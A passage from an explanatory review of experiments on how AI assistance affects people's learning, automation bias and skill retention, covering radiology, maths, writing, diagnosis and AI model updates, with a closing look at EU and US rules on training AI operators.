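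The second group gained almost ten points from using the AI on 15 scans. During those scans, they rejected 75.6% of the AI's wrong predictions and only 13.8% of its right ones, so they were not just copying. They also did better than the third group, which suggests that people learn more from using an AI than from watching someone else's cases with its output added. But the second group had seen the AI on 15 cases instead of ten, more recently, and with the full list of features, any of which could explain the difference.

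The third group's result shows that trainees can learn from probabilities without an explanation of them. He, Li and colleagues compare this to how a machine-learning model learns from labelled examples. But the probabilities alone did not improve the match between confidence and accuracy.

An earlier draft of the paper estimated that experienced radiologists get 78% to 93% of comparable scans right, based on observation at the hospital and the opinion of a panel of senior radiologists. Trainees who had AI at both stages reached 81.3%, inside that range. But no radiologists read the 30 test scans, and trainees who had never seen the AI came within a fraction of a point of the range on the last 15, after less than an hour and a half of teaching. The trainees probably scored this well because the test scans were easier than the ones the radiologists usually read, not because they had nearly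 caught up with the radiologists.

### Three readers and one vote

At this hospital, a doctor who suspects lung cancer often asks a colleague for a second opinion, and asks a third if the two disagree. This works like a majority vote, and its value depends on whether the doctors make the same mistakes. Suppose three readers each judge ten scans and get seven right:

| Scans misread by reader A | By reader B | By reader C | Right by majority vote |
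|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 7 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 6 |

In the first row, the vote adds nothing because the readers share every error. In the second, whenever one reader is wrong, the other two outvote them. The third row shows that a vote can do worse than its members when their errors overlap in pairs. If the errors were independent, meaning that one reader's mistake made another's neither more nor less likely, the vote would get 7.84 right on average (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784).

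AI training could make trainees' errors more alike, because they all learn from the same machine. For each mistake a trainee made, He, Li and colleagues first counted how many of the other 83 trainees had misread the same scan. The average was 47 without any AI, 41 after the AI workshop alone, 26 with AI only during the test, and 21 with both. But this count falls whenever people make fewer errors. The workshop cut errors by 10%, close to the drop of about 12% from 47 to 41, so that drop is very weak evidence about whether the remaining errors were more varied.

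Their other measure accounts for the trainees' accuracy. They grouped the trainees into hypothetical committees of three, took a majority vote on each scan, and compared the committees' accuracy with what it would have been if the trainees' errors were independent. The shortfall is the accuracy lost because trainees made the same errors.

| AI in training and test | Average trainee | Vote of three | Vote if errors were independent | Shortfall (points) |
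|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First study, all 30 scans** | | | | |
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| Test only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |
| **Second study, last 15 scans, all unaided** | | | | |
| None | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% | 5.2 |
| First 15 test scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% | 2.6 |
| Workshop only, reduced version | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% | 5.8 |

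By this measure, trainees' errors became slightly more alike when they saw the AI only in the workshop, and less alike when they used it on the test scans. The decrease was larger and lasted after the AI was removed. The increase is doubtful and might not appear in a new class of trainees. The researchers report that all these differences are statistically significant, but they tested them on 5,000 random regroupings of the same trainees, and with that many regroupings even a tiny difference will be significant. Even if the increase is real, better individual accuracy outweighed it, so committees trained in the AI workshop still outperformed committees that had never seen the AI.

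Trainees who consulted the same AI made fewer errors in common, probably because its good advice helped most on scans that fool nearly every beginner, which are the source of most shared errors. The AI also gave bad advice on only five scans, and trainees rejected most of it. He, Li and colleagues suggest instead that trainees who compared the AI's prediction with their own judgment each developed their own way of reading scans. If the tool were less accurate or its users more trusting, its mistakes could spread through the whole group.

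### When help leaves people weaker

Other experiments have found the opposite effect on skill. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with their textbooks and notes, a second with a GPT-4 chatbot that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with a version that drew on teachers' input and was designed to give hints instead of answers.

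When Bastani and colleagues took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm. The researchers concluded that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a more capable one would make it easier for students to hand over the work.

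A newer experiment with adults had a similar result. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and did not finish the learning task significantly faster. Developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, but they chose to delegate, so weaker or less interested developers may have been more likely to do so.

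These developers were professionals, but new to the library. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that whether someone is a learner depends on the particular skill as well as the person. An experienced worker who moves to a new kind of case can therefore be as exposed to this problem as a beginner.

### Better letters with less work

The result for writing is more encouraging. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 2,238 people five principles of clear professional writing, then had them rewrite a bad cover letter. Some practised with an AI tool that instantly revised the letter according to the principles, some practised alone, and some didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI.

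People who had practised with AI wrote letters 0.38 standard deviations better than those who had practised alone, although they had typed about a quarter as much and reported less effort. The advantage was just as large the next day. By then, people who had practised alone were no better than those who hadn't practised at all. Another 150 people saw the study's design and predicted its results, and nearly two-thirds of them expected practising alone to help more than practising with AI.

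The main measure somewhat favours the AI because raters scored the letters on the same five principles the tool applied. When other raters chose which of two applicants they would rather interview, they picked letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from people who had practised alone 50% of the time, a small but real difference.

A second experiment compared the tool with 49 professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience. People who had practised with AI scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on the five principles than people who had received an editor's comments, but were no more likely to win the hypothetical interview. In a third experiment, people who only read an AI-revised letter improved as much as people who had practised with the tool. Lira and colleagues conclude that people learned from the AI's examples.

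### Recommendations, explanations and avocados

Decision support usually offers a recommendation, often with a reason, rather than finished work. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested what people learn from the recommendation and from the reason. Participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being a significant source of fat, and each fact was used in three questions. The first measured what people already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third measured what they had learned.

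The learning score is the share of the possible improvement that people achieved:

learning = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

Someone who went from 50% to 67% would get 0.34. If the percentage fell, the researchers divided the change by the first percentage instead. Each experiment compared one form of AI help with two kinds of ordinary feedback.

| AI help on the second question | Learning from the AI help | Learning from "right" or "wrong" alone | Learning from "right" or "wrong" with an explanation |
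|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation shown at once | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Person decides, then sees recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three forms of AI help improved people's answers while the help was available. Only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than being told "right" or "wrong", and a repeat of that experiment with new participants gave the same result. People given only the explanation were told, for example, that avocados are fatty but not which meal to choose, so they had to connect the fact to the meals themselves.

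The second row matters for onboarding because practice software often asks learners to decide before they see the AI's advice. Deciding first allows the software to record their initial judgment, but here it taught them nothing extra. The same explanations worked well as feedback. People learned from feedback whether they had been right, whereas the AI gave an opinion they had been warned might be wrong. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people read feedback on their own answer more carefully than optional advice.

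The simulated AI was always right, so the experiments don't show what happens when people learn from a mistaken explanation. The screen also drew attention to the explanation when it appeared alone, and otherwise to the recommended answer. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from explanations alone, scoring 0.39 compared with 0.26 for the rest.

### Timing, complete answers or effort?

These results may differ because AI can help or harm depending on when people see it, whether it gives them the answer, or how hard they work.

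| Task | What the AI provided | When | Later performance without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung scans | Probability of cancer | In a workshop or during the task | Better |
| Maths | Answers on request | During practice | Worse |
| Maths | Hints | During practice | Little or no harm |
| Programming | Help on request | While learning | Worse |
| Cover letters | A complete rewrite | During practice | Better |
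| Meals | Recommendation and explanation | Before or after deciding | No better than hearing "right" or "wrong" |
| Meals | Explanation only | Before deciding | Better |

The timing of AI help explains the least about whether practice builds skill. Using AI during practice made maths students worse but letter writers better. In the meals experiments, people didn't learn from a recommendation whether they saw it before or after making their decision.

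Whether the AI gives complete answers explains the results better, but not fully. Withholding complete answers seems to have protected the maths students' learning and helped people learn about meals. But people who used the cover-letter tool still learned, even though it did the whole job for them. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) found something similar in maths. Across its 274 participants, learning gains were 17% with worked solutions written by ChatGPT and 1.85% with no help. A worked solution shows the method as well as the result, so whether an answer shows the method may matter more than whether it is complete.

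Withholding answers isn't a reliable remedy either. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built software that chose between four kinds of assistance for each person and case, including explanations without recommendations. One version chose whichever kind past data suggested would teach the most. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, they compared it with a version designed for immediate accuracy. People learned significantly more from the teaching version only in the first experiment, and only if they were people who don't much enjoy hard thinking.

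*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* argues that people develop skill by working through the difficult parts of a task. If so, an assistant that does those parts for novices also keeps them from developing the skill. The programmers who delegated fit this account, but the letter writers don't, because they worked less and learned more. Struggling with a bad letter may teach novices very little if nobody shows them a good one.

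A fourth possibility is that the results differ because of what the people without AI were doing. Practising letters alone taught people almost nothing, so practice with AI only had to teach them a little to look better. Trainees reading lung scans alone were in a similar position, since the paper mentions no feedback on the test scans. The maths students without AI, by contrast, had textbooks and notes on the topics they were practising. AI may therefore seem to teach well when compared with guessing without feedback, but poorly when compared with proper study. Workplace onboarding could resemble either situation, depending on whether the employer provides feedback.

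However, the comparison group can't explain the meals results, where recommendations did no better than being told only "right" or "wrong". The best-fitting explanation is that people learn when they work out how the answer follows from the case. Lung trainees could see the scan beside the prediction and compete for a prize, and letter writers could see their own sentences improved. Someone who asks a chatbot to solve an equation can get the answer without working out how to reach it. This explanation is a guess, because none of these experiments measured attention directly or varied timing, completeness and effort separately on the same task.

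## Does the training carry over to real work?

Most of the experiments described so far tested people soon after practice, on cases much like the ones they had practised. Employers also need people to apply what they learned to real cases under working conditions (transfer) and to still be able to do so months later (retention). Some of the most relevant recent trials tested physicians who had taken a course on AI.

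### Trained physicians and faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references.

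The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive correct recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the answers came from.

| | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
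|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Both differences were highly significant, but they are averages over all six cases, including the three in which both groups got good advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

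Faulty advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the trial, even though they had all taken 20 hours of training. Because everyone was trained, the trial can't show whether the training helped. That would have required untrained physicians in both groups. Suppose untrained physicians scored 80% with correct advice. If they scored 56% with faulty advice, a drop of 24 points, the training would have prevented ten points of harm. If they scored 66%, it would have prevented none. If they scored 72%, the training would have made physicians more vulnerable, perhaps by making them more comfortable with the model.

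The course was also broader than training on a particular tool. Lessons on the kinds of patients this model tends to misdiagnose might have worked better, but they might not have covered the errors the researchers inserted.

Trained physicians can also underuse good advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan, 58 of whom finished. All had taken AI training, and the researchers randomly gave some of them access to a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, but the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it.

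*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* contrasts that large benefit with an earlier trial, in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, and suggests that language models may help more when users have had AI literacy training. This is plausible, but the two trials used different physicians and cases, and neither assigned the training at random.

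### Knowing that the AI changed your mind

Medical students have a further difficulty because they are new to diagnosis as well as to the tool. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then a practice case with a chatbot. Students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after consulting the chatbot, then rated how much it had influenced them.

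The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated it as more influential than the remaining students did. They seem to have noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Hayden and colleagues recommend a discussion with teachers afterwards, where students could find this out. Their study had no untrained group either, so it doesn't show whether the lecture made students better at judging the chatbot.

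A warning at the moment of decision may help where earlier training has not. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings came from three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

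In the earlier experiment with photographs of traffic lights, on-screen advice gave trained people no additional benefit. That advice applied to a whole category of photographs, whereas these ratings applied to individual cases, which may explain the difference. The ratings may work less well outside a trial, because other models can probably recognise an error a researcher has planted but may share the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own. They would then rate bad advice highly.

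### What changes on the job

None of these trials varied the stakes, the workload, the wait for an outcome or the supervisor's attitude, so the evidence on how each affects trained people is indirect.

Mistakes in practice harm nobody when the patients are fictitious. Real consequences could make people check the AI more carefully, or make them follow it because a mistake would be easier to defend if the AI had made it too. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that specialists copied a chatbot's assessment in real clinics, where they saw patients with or without it. An algorithm used to distinguish the two sets of clinical notes did little better than chance, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly.

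This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the specialists could catch errors. If the chatbot usually wrote what a specialist would have written, the notes would look alike whether or not the specialists copied its text. A few harmful mistakes could also go unnoticed among many ordinary notes.

Workload may affect whether the training carries over to real work. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that complacency about automation arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Someone who has practised on one case at a time may never have faced those conditions. In Allegheny County, one screener usually followed the score more when in a hurry, although that is one person's account. A course could include a session with a time limit and a second task, such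 as answering messages, to see whether learners still check the AI's advice.

Practice sets and experiments often contain far more AI errors than real work does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

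| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in only 120 of them, or about one in 44, compared with about one in three for the later mammograms. With the AI's help, the pathologists also corrected 477 of the diagnoses they had got wrong without it.

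Rarer errors do less harm in total, but people may be less ready for each one. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, lengthening the run of correct diagnoses from five to 20 made no measurable difference, but 20 is less than half the average gap between errors in the pathology trial.

Workers may not learn for months, if ever, how a case ended. Without the correct answers, people in the experiment by Jones and colleagues could fail to notice even that a model was always wrong. Workers may likewise get no sign of whether they are applying a lesson well or badly.

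A course can teach workers to reject bad AI recommendations, but their supervisors may make it hard to do so. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory label. In interviews, they described pressure not to override labels, but the interviews don't show how many overrides this pressure prevented. An employer that looked only at final decisions might conclude that the training had failed even though workers had spotted the AI's mistakes. Recording each worker's judgment before the supervisor's would show whether they had spotted them. Supervisors could also take the course to learn what a justified override looks like.

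There is also little evidence about how long the effects of training last. The cover-letter experiment retested people after a day, and one of the control-room experiments tested its participants after a week. An employer could measure retention by giving staff ten closed cases, including a few with AI errors, three months after the course and comparing their scores with those from the first day. The cases would have to be new, because staff might remember the old answers without remembering what they learned from them.

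### When an update makes a learned rule wrong

Even perfectly remembered training can cause mistakes if the tool changes. Suppose a hospital's AI misreads 20 of 100 scans from an old scanner and none of 100 from a new one. A doctor who reads 95% of scans correctly without the AI learns to ignore it on scans from the old scanner and accept its answer on the rest.

The developer then releases a better version, which makes only 12 errors. All 12 are on scans from the new scanner.

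| | Original AI | Updated AI, same habits | Updated AI, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 180 right | 188 right | 188 right |
| Scans from the old scanner | 95 (doctor decides) | 95 (doctor decides) | 100 (AI decides) |
| Scans from the new scanner | 100 (AI decides) | 88 (AI decides) | 95 (doctor decides) |
| Doctor and AI together | 195 right | 183 right | 195 right |

The AI now gets eight more scans right, but the doctor using it gets 12 fewer right despite following the training exactly.

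Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with an online game. Crowdworkers decided whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Its errors followed a pattern based on visible features. For example, it might fail on every blue square. For each object, players could either accept the advice, earning four cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the computer work out the correct answer and earn nothing.

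A player who always accepted the advice would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so players could make money only by learning when the AI failed. After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. For example, the AI might still fail on small blue squares but no longer on large ones. For others, it also introduced errors on objects the AI had previously got right.

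Compared with players who had no update, those whose updated AI made no new errors did better and those whose updated AI made new errors did worse, even though their AI was more accurate. The harm came from what they had learned, because someone who had learned nothing and accepted every answer would have earned an average of one cent per object after the update (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1).

The players' results recovered as they learned the new pattern, but they found out after every object whether they had been right. A worker who rarely learns the outcome of a case could keep following an outdated rule for much longer. The game also left out skill at the task, since nobody could learn to spot a defective object by looking at it. Real workers might notice some new errors themselves.

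Bansal and colleagues measure the risk with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

In the scanner example, the old version got 180 scans right and the new version gets 168 of those right, so the score is 0.93. The new version could still be unsafe, because all 12 new errors are on scans where the doctor had learned to trust the AI. An employer therefore needs to know where the new errors are as well as how many there are.

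Some updates change far more. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version always performed better overall, but its compatibility score ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Developers can make an update more compatible by penalizing new errors during training. In these tests, a moderate penalty did this with little loss of performance, but a strong one could make the model noticeably worse.

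Retraining would have to cover the cases where the best action has changed. The doctor needs to learn to check scans from the new scanner and to stop ignoring the AI on scans from the old one. A doctor who learned only the first lesson would still make five unnecessary mistakes. The developer could find what has changed by running both versions of the AI on the same past cases and comparing their errors. The session could then be shorter than the original course because it could skip the lessons that still apply.

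### What the law requires

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act originally required organisations that develop or use AI to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy, taking account of people's knowledge and experience and the context in which they will use the AI, but employers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the change as a relaxation but stresses that the duty is still mandatory.

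Article 4 doesn't mention practice cases or tests, so a briefing could satisfy it in some workplaces. The European Commission must publish examples of how to comply. These could recommend practice, but they wouldn't be legally binding.

The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and in decisions about public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, remain aware of automation bias and override the systems' output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters for workers like those in Allegheny County, who may know that a score is wrong but feel unable to say so.

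The 2026 amendment postponed both articles without changing their wording. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by product safety law. For some of those products, the Commission may limit the requirements of Article 14 where other EU law gives at least equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

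Article 26 comes closer than Article 4 to requiring proof of competence, because an employer can't comply by offering a course that leaves people incompetent. But it doesn't specify a test, a passing score or an amount of practice.

In the United States, federal agencies have a more specific duty to train the people who operate AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires that operators of "high-impact" AI receive "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight". AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, among other things. The training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it, so a general course on AI would not be enough.

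Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following these rules, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. The rules have exceptions for small pilot programmes and national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. The memorandum doesn't apply to private employers or to county agencies such as the one in Allegheny.

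Its definition of a "significant modification" also covers the problem that Bansal and colleagues studied, a change to an AI system that makes earlier training misleading to users. Agencies must plan to reassess a system after such a change, but the training rule requires only periodic sessions and doesn't specifically require one after an update. An operator could therefore work with outdated habits until the next scheduled session.

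The assessment requirement could mean a test of competence, but the memorandum doesn't define assessment or require simulated cases. An agency might try to meet the requirement with a quiz on the system's accuracy and limitations. The crowdworkers who wrote accurate rules about an AI and then failed to follow them would probably have passed such a quiz.
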